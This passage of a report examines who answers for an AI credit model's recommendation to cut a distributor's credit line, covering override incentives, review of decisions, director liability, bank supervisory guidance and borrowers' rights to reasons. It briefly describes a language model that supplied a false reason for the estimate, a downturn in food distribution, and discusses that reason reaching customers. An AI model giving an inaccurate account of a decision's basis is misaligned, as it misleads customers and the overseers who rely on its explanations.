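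Paperwork can add to the pressure. If an override requires a three-page memo and an acceptance takes one click, a busy officer will accept. Whenever the model and the officers disagree, the bank should ask for reasons of similar length for either choice. It should also promise in writing that a bad result alone won't count against an officer whose override rested on a fact the model lacked, a failed test or a cost the model ignored. In the distributor's case, the reason for an override is that waiting costs little and could bring new evidence. The promise should not cover an officer who gives no reason or ignores evidence in the file.

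### Signs that the assignment has failed

An arrangement can look sound on paper even when nobody is exercising judgment. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* asks firms that have named an accountable person whether that person has ever overruled the system. Every sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, so the bank should investigate before it disciplines anyone.

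| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve recommendations in seconds | Most are routine | Time only the cases where the model and the officers disagree |
| Officers never override | Earlier checks removed the faulty outputs | Estimate how many faults should remain |
| The owner can't refuse | The bank chose full automation for small, simple loans | Name the manager who chose it as the owner |
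| Officers don't open the explanation | They relied on other evidence | Look for that evidence in the file |
| Customers hear reasons that are not in the record | Staff simplified the wording | Compare a sample of letters with the test results |

The bank can quantify the second sign. If 30% of disagreements involve a faulty output and an officer follows the model in 20 of them, the chance that all 20 outputs were sound is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. The officer has almost certainly missed a faulty output. But if the officer sees only cases that have passed the data check, about 9% are faulty, and the chance that all 20 were sound is about 16%. That would justify looking at more cases but not accusing the officer. After 60 such cases without an override, the chance would be less than 1%.

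Speed can be misleading because managers usually welcome it. Tech Policy Press warns that a system may look successful because it processes more work in the short term, while weakening the vigilance people need for later judgments. A shorter review time is an improvement only if officers still catch the faults. An owner who can't refuse is a more basic failure, because training and reminders can't fix it. The German loan consultants, who were in this position, could fairly answer for what they told customers, but the managers who had removed their discretion should have answered for the loan decisions.

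### The same decision with two endings

Suppose the chief risk officer approves the three-month delay and the distributor defaults in the second month, before the sales ledger arrives. The bank loses $8 million. The officer overrode the model's recommendation to cut, and so is the obvious person to blame.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two ways to grade such a decision. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts AI advice that turns out to be correct and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. The officer failed by that standard. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if a person defers to the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. The paper argues against grading by outcome, because nobody knows the outcome when deciding.

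A strategy-based review would start with the decision record, which set out the risk, the cost of waiting and the events that would trigger an immediate cut. If none of those events happened before the distributor failed, the officer kept to the plan, and the committee should treat the loss as the result of a risk the bank knowingly took. The developers are not obviously at fault, since their model gave a warning. Nor is the account manager, who only passed on the decision.

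The committee can still think the officer was wrong to wait. Waiting was easiest to defend if a cut would have driven away the distributor's other business, because waiting then cost the least. If one phone call could have shown that this business was safe, the committee could fairly criticise the officer for not making it. That criticism would be just as valid if the distributor had survived.

If the borrower survives and meets all the recorded conditions for keeping the full line, the officer will look wise. But survival was likely anyway, so it would only slightly lower the probability that the model was sound, from 91.3% to about 91.0%. A default would raise that probability to about 99%. Neither figure measures whether it was reasonable to wait for the ledger.

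The committee should therefore reach the same verdict on the decision in both cases. It may still treat the cases differently in other ways. An $8 million loss justifies a more thorough investigation, which may uncover facts that would otherwise be missed, and legal liability can depend on the harm.

The risk of inconsistent judgment is greatest when the officer did make a mistake. Suppose the ledger arrived in the fourth week and showed that the buyer was two months behind, but the officer never opened it. If the distributor then defaults, someone will find the unopened file and the officer may be fired. If the distributor survives, probably nobody will look, although the officer was equally careless. The committee can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of decisions that turned out well and by having someone assess each record without knowing the result.

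The firm should also include experienced lenders on the review panel alongside model specialists. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who rated their own AI expertise highly blamed the AI more after a failure. A panel of only model specialists might therefore be too quick to conclude that the software was at fault.

Results become more useful as they accumulate. If the officer made 50 decisions like this one, each with a default risk of about 3.4% over three months, the bank should expect one or two defaults during the waits. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, the chance of six or more would be less than 1%, so the committee would have good reason to question the officer's estimates. But if most of the 50 were food distributors and the sector had collapsed, the defaults would not be independent,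 and the committee should first ask why the bank had lent so much to one industry.

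## What law and supervisors require of directors, firms and vendors

Whatever standard the risk committee chooses for judging the chief credit officer, it can't change what the bank owes to shareholders, supervisors and customers. Statutes and court rulings bind the bank, while supervisory guidance and governance codes mostly don't. Courts have yet to apply many of the older rules to AI, so much of what lawyers have written about it is prediction.

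### When courts defer to directors

Delaware's company law reaches far beyond the state because about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 had incorporated there by 2022, according to figures cited in *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026). Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. Unless a shareholder can overcome that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise.

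Directors can lose this protection by failing to inform themselves. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent in how they had decided to sell their company. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement, though the buyer was paying well above the market price. Delaware then allowed companies to free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A director who carelessly followed an AI system would therefore seldom have to pay damages unless there was also disloyalty or bad faith.

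Commentators disagree somewhat about how much AI will change what courts require of directors. The law firm Fenwick, in its guide *AI in the Boardroom*, expects courts to give strategic decisions about AI the usual deference. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, expect that directors will have to gather more information and use it more carefully because of AI. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, sees a risk both in ignoring an accurate model, which may become a standard tool, and in following an opaque one, which may have a flaw the board can't see.

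### Whether software can count as an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. In Brehm v. Eisner (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said a shareholder could defeat this defence by showing, for example, that the directors didn't rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert had advised.

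The section refers to experts as persons. Mojica reports that every case so far has concerned information that people gathered and produced, and concludes that AI doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives the same interpretation. These are interpretations, not court rulings, but a board would be taking a risk by relying directly on a model's output and expecting the section to protect it.

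The bank's committee can largely avoid the problem by relying on the chief credit officer, who has tested the 14% and can answer questions about it. The defence would be weaker if the officer had forwarded the model's output without testing it. Mojica asks whether directors are protected when they rely on experts who themselves rely on AI, and Delaware law is not yet clear on this. The section protects only directors, so the chief credit officer can't use it unless he or she is one.

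Langenbucher argues that AI resembles neither a calculator nor a human adviser. The law expects directors to check a tool's quality and to question an expert. A director who suspects that a human expert's data don't suit the company can ask whether better data would change the advice, but may be unable to find this out from an opaque model. An explainable model would show which variables mattered, but that wouldn't help if the mistake was elsewhere.

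Her argument is strongest when the company can't test the model. The bank's analyst has already rerun the model with normal month-end drawing, which answers at least one of the questions a director might ask. Langenbucher accepts that such tests are possible, but says they don't give the director the causal explanation a human expert would. She doesn't propose a new rule. In her view, the law first needs a better account of how people make decisions with AI.

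German law is more demanding. Directors have to prove that they acted with care, and in a 2011 case about a capital increase, Germany's highest civil court held that they must also check whether an expert's advice is plausible. According to Langenbucher, directors do this by comparing the advice with their own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition. A counterintuitive recommendation initially fails that comparison, so a German board would presumably need other evidence to follow it, such as the default rate among past borrowers with the same two weak points.

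### The duty to oversee

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee the company. This duty of oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's Caremark decision (1996). In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both require bad faith, so directors aren't liable merely because the system works badly.

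Two later cases show when directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In the Citigroup case of 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors should have recognised the danger of subprime mortgages, because it was unwilling to hold them liable under the duty of oversight for misjudging business risk. A default by the distributor would look much more like Citigroup's losses than the listeria outbreak. A board that learned its bank was sending customers false reasons for credit decisions, and did nothing, would be at greater risk of liability.

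Since a 2023 ruling involving McDonald's, officers as well as directors have owed a duty of oversight, generally within their own areas of responsibility. If the chief credit officer learned that the model was breaking the law and deliberately didn't tell the board, a shareholder could rely on that ruling to sue the officer.

No one yet knows how courts will apply these cases to opaque models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that directors don't have to understand how a model works internally but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* suggests that a court might find that a company had no adequate reporting system if neither its managers nor its directors could understand the model behind its decisions. *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*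 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) points out that opacity makes internal monitoring harder.

Mojica worries about the opposite result. She imagines a board whose AI system is supposed to flag illegal payments but catches only 40% of them. The directors might escape liability because they had a system. Her prediction is plausible under existing Delaware law, which sets a high standard for bad faith, and she wants Delaware to change its law.

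### South Africa's code and Britain's senior managers

South Africa's code of corporate governance addresses AI directly. The Institute of Directors in South Africa launched the code, King V, on 31 October 2025 (Padayachee, 2025, *King V refines technology governance frameworks rather than reinventing them*). The *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (Institute of Directors in South Africa, 2025) defines accountability as accepting the obligation to answer for the results of one's responsibilities, "even those that have been delegated". The board should ensure that the company's use of AI respects values including explainability, and that people can oversee and override its AI systems to a degree that matches the risk.

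Organisations that adopt King V, which isn't legislation, "apply and explain", meaning they apply its principles and give reasons when they change or leave out a recommended practice. Under King V, governance is judged mainly by its consequences, whereas Delaware courts look mainly at how directors reached a decision. Those consequences are broad, such as an ethical culture and legitimacy, so one bad loan wouldn't show that a bank's board had failed.

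South African directors also have duties under the Companies Act and court decisions. In a 1980 case, a judge held that directors may rely on information from others but must consider it properly and exercise their own judgment. Elani Vogel, a manager at the consultancy Loxton Forensics, says that directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule (Davison, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). She recommends that human experts validate the output before the directors consider it. The duty to exercise judgment is established law, but Vogel's application of it to AI is a prediction.

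Britain puts more weight on named individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area for not taking the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove this failure and can't rely on a bad outcome alone.

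In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT platform in 2018. Abarca hadn't done enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready. A senior manager who accepted a vendor's assurance that its AI credit model worked could be in a similar position.

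The PRA also expects banks covered by its 2023 principles on model risk to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing that risk. But the regime has no separate senior role for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year that would include who should answer for harm from AI, but the request doesn't change anyone's duties.

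### What American bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026 three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means that reviewers should analyse a model critically from its development onwards. They need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed.

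Managers affected by a model may question its methods or assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", and the agencies see such discussions as a way to improve the model. This supports the credit officers who challenged the 14%, but doesn't give them a right to overrule it. Their disagreement would count as effective challenge only if they also had the technical expertise or could bring in someone who did.

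Under the guidance, validators may examine the theory behind a model, but for some models the agencies consider it more practical to measure interpretability or compare results with those of other models. The bank might therefore be able to validate its model without a proven theory of why month-end drawing leads to default. Validators should also compare predictions with outcomes and monitor whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less reliable.

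The agencies also let the bank decide its own organisational structure. They care more about the rigour of validation than about the validators' place in that structure, so a separate reporting line is a sensible precaution but not a requirement.

The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rely on such theories. The 14% estimate is clearly covered, but the rule that turns it into an $8 million limit may not be, depending on how the bank designed it. The bank should review the rule anyway, because it cuts the distributor's funding by $12 million.

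SR 26-2 isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks won't face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) likewise says that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

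The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions, but it covers other AI models. At the bank, SR 26-2 therefore applies to the model that produced the 14% but not to the language model that gave a downturn in food distribution as the reason. A bank is still supposed to find suitable controls for excluded systems. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticised this for leaving bankers to work out the hardest questions by themselves.

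In early November the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions might therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

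The bank should choose its language model's tier by how officers use the text, even if drafting internal documents seems low-risk. If officers approve a $12 million cut because of a false paragraph, the consequences could be as serious as if the model had made the decision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and leaves the bank's legal duties unchanged, even where opacity makes an outcome harder to explain.

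*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. The federal agencies also announced in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Such a request helps agencies decide whether to act but imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026).

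### Accepting less explanation for better performance

SR 26-2 doesn't specify how much explanation a bank may give up for accuracy. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, suggests an answer, but it gives the writers' own views and doesn't bind any supervisor.

Only a few national authorities were found to have guidelines on model risk, and many of these guidelines didn't mention explainability. They still implied a need for it, because they expected boards to understand models and validators to judge whether the design was sound. A strict reading of these expectations could rule out deep neural networks.

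Under their proposal, a bank that wants a complex model should first justify choosing it over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. A supervisor could then allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if the shortfall is limited and the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The supervisor would also consider the risk of using the model.

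The bank would also need safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, closer monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. An automatic circuit breaker could stop the model in extreme conditions, and for important uses the bank should be ready to switch it off quickly. Where complex models determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict them to certain kinds of loan or limit how far they can reduce the requirement.

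This is a reasonable compromise, but the performance test would exclude many models. On the TabArena benchmark, the error gap between XGBoost and a readable EBM was small, so a bank would struggle to justify XGBoost on that evidence alone. The case for the newest tabular foundation models is stronger. Either way, the bank would need results from its own loans, including some made in a downturn, because a model that is clearly better in good years may lose that advantage in a downturn, when accuracy matters most.

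The safeguards also catch some problems better than others. A consistency test would detect an estimate that jumped from 14% to 4% overnight, but not a stable pattern that the bank had created by cutting credit lines. Human oversight would help with that pattern only if someone knew to look at the records of those cuts.

The American rules that the paper reviewed are no longer in force. SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk, in which it had asked banks to decide whether a model was explainable enough for its use. The new guidance gives banks more freedom but doesn't adopt the institute's two-stage test.

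### The reasons that American lenders owe

Customers' rights are more definite. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give businesses as well as consumers reasons for adverse action. Cutting one customer's credit line generally counts as adverse action, unless the customer agrees to the change or the bank acts because the account is inactive, overdue or in default. The distributor has always paid on time, so if the bank is American, the rule would normally cover the cut.

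A distributor with a $20 million credit line almost certainly has annual revenue above $1 million, and the regulation gives businesses of that size a weaker version of the right. The bank must tell the distributor about the cut within a reasonable time, and can do so orally. It must give written reasons only if the distributor asks for them in writing within 60 days. The bank would save time by including the reasons in its first letter.

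The reasons must be specific, and they must be the main ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the decision followed internal policy. The official commentary on the regulation adds two points that are especially relevant to counterintuitive recommendations:

- The lender must disclose the factors it actually used, even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
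- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The bank could probably comply by citing dependence on one buyer and heavy month-end drawing. It couldn't cite the downturn in food distribution, which didn't affect the estimate, so giving a false rationale would be a legal problem as well as misleading. But the bank wouldn't have to explain that the danger came from the combination of the two factors, or show that this combination leads to default. As this report uses the terms, the law requires a short explanation and hardly any justification.

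For scoring systems, the commentary lets lenders identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different lists of factors, even when both lists are accurate, so the bank should record which comparison it chose and use it consistently.

### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by computer if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered whether this covered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

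The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not owe the applicant an explanation of a decision. Not every score counts as a decision under the ruling. A lender whose staff genuinely weigh the score against other evidence has a better argument that it didn't determine the outcome.

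In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

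Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that trade secrecy doesn't automatically override the customer's right, but it didn't require the company to hand over its algorithm either. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer can see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness:

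| Article | What it requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026; originally 2 August 2026 |
| 26 | Firms that use the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. | The same |
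| 86 | Firms must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person whom it seriously affects. | 2 August 2026, but with uncertain force before December 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not the article itself, which covers only those systems. A customer could argue that the right under Article 86 already exists, and a lender could reply that it does not yet apply to any system. The article is also limited to cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR may remain the more useful law for many borrowers.

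None of these European rights would help the distributor if it is a company, because the GDPR protects people and the AI Act's credit category covers only people's creditworthiness. Its owner might have a claim if the bank had scored the owner personally as a guarantor. A large business customer therefore has a clearer right to reasons in the United States than in the EU.

### What a firm can pass to a vendor

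If the bank had bought its credit model instead of building it, the bank would still be expected under SR 26-2 to understand the model's design and performance, validate it and monitor its results. The guidance recognises that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this can make compliance hard, because some authorities expect an independent party to validate models and the vendor may refuse to explain how its model works or what data it was trained on. The bank would then have to explain the model without the evidence the vendor holds.

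The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap by putting some duties on the company that produces the score. An American employment case may do something similar. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

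In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or released the employers from their own duties.

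A borrower might try a similar argument against a vendor of credit models. Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, and a vendor whose model effectively sets a credit limit arguably does. Mobley's case doesn't settle this, because it involves different laws and the ruling came at an early stage. The argument would be weaker if the vendor supplied only a risk estimate and the bank set the limit with its own rule.

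European product liability law won't help the bank much either, so it would have to rely mainly on its contract. New EU rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make it easier for injured people to obtain evidence from manufacturers. But they compensate people for harms such as injury and damaged property, and don't cover a bank's loss on a bad loan.

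A contract can shift some of the cost of a failure to the vendor, but not the bank's duties to its supervisor or customers. The vendor may not cover much of the cost either, because vendors commonly cap their liability at a multiple of the fees. For example, if the bank paid $300,000 a year and the contract capped liability at one year's fees, the vendor would cover less than 4% of an $8 million loss. The bank would also have to prove that the vendor had broken a promise, which is difficult if the contract promises only that the software will work as described.

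Rights to evidence may therefore be worth more than a promise of compensation. Before signing, the bank should ask for:

- a description of the training data, the definition of default and the known weaknesses
- the right to run the model on altered records, so that staff can test an explanation
- notice before each update, and access to the old version for as long as someone might challenge its decisions
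- logs of inputs and outputs, and help in answering supervisors, courts and customers
- permission to show confidential material to an independent validator or a supervisor

A large bank may get most of these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. A bank should insist most on the right to rerun the model, which lets it test stated reasons without seeing any code. If the vendor refuses, the bank would have trouble knowing whether the reasons it sends to customers are true, and it should use another model for decisions that require reasons.

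### What the bank would have to produce

The documents the bank needs depend on who asks for them. The table assumes that the bank operates in the United States, unless an entry names another jurisdiction.

| Who asks | What the bank would produce | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder suing the directors in Delaware | Minutes and papers showing that the committee informed itself about the model, received reports on its faults and responded to warnings | Established duties, but little or no case law on reliance on AI |
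| A federal examiner | The model's purpose, data, validation, monitoring and known limits, and proof that critics could get it changed; for the language model, its permitted use and controls | Guidance; supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws |
| The distributor | Prompt notice of the cut, and the specific main reasons in writing if it asks within 60 days | Binding |
| The distributor's owner, if an EU bank had scored the owner automatically | An intelligible account of how it used the owner's data, possibly with a counterfactual | Binding under the GDPR if the score largely decided the outcome |
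| A British regulator investigating a senior manager | The statement of responsibilities, and evidence of the steps the manager took to prevent a breach | Binding |

The decision record from the invented case would supply much of this, including the two estimates, the tests and the reasons for waiting. It lacks the general evidence an examiner would want, such as validation reports and the model's results across all borrowers. It also lacks a legal review of whether the loan agreement allows the bank to reduce the line. An accurate explanation of the 14% wouldn't protect the bank if it had promised the full $20 million for another two years.

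The bank should keep the evidence longer than the law requires. For a business of this size, Regulation B sets a minimum of 60 days after the bank announces the cut, or 12 months if the distributor asks for reasons or asks the bank to keep the records. But a lawsuit or an examination could come years later, when the bank may have retrained the model or changed vendors. Unless the bank stored the old model with the distributor's original data, nobody could rerun the tests behind the reasons it gave.
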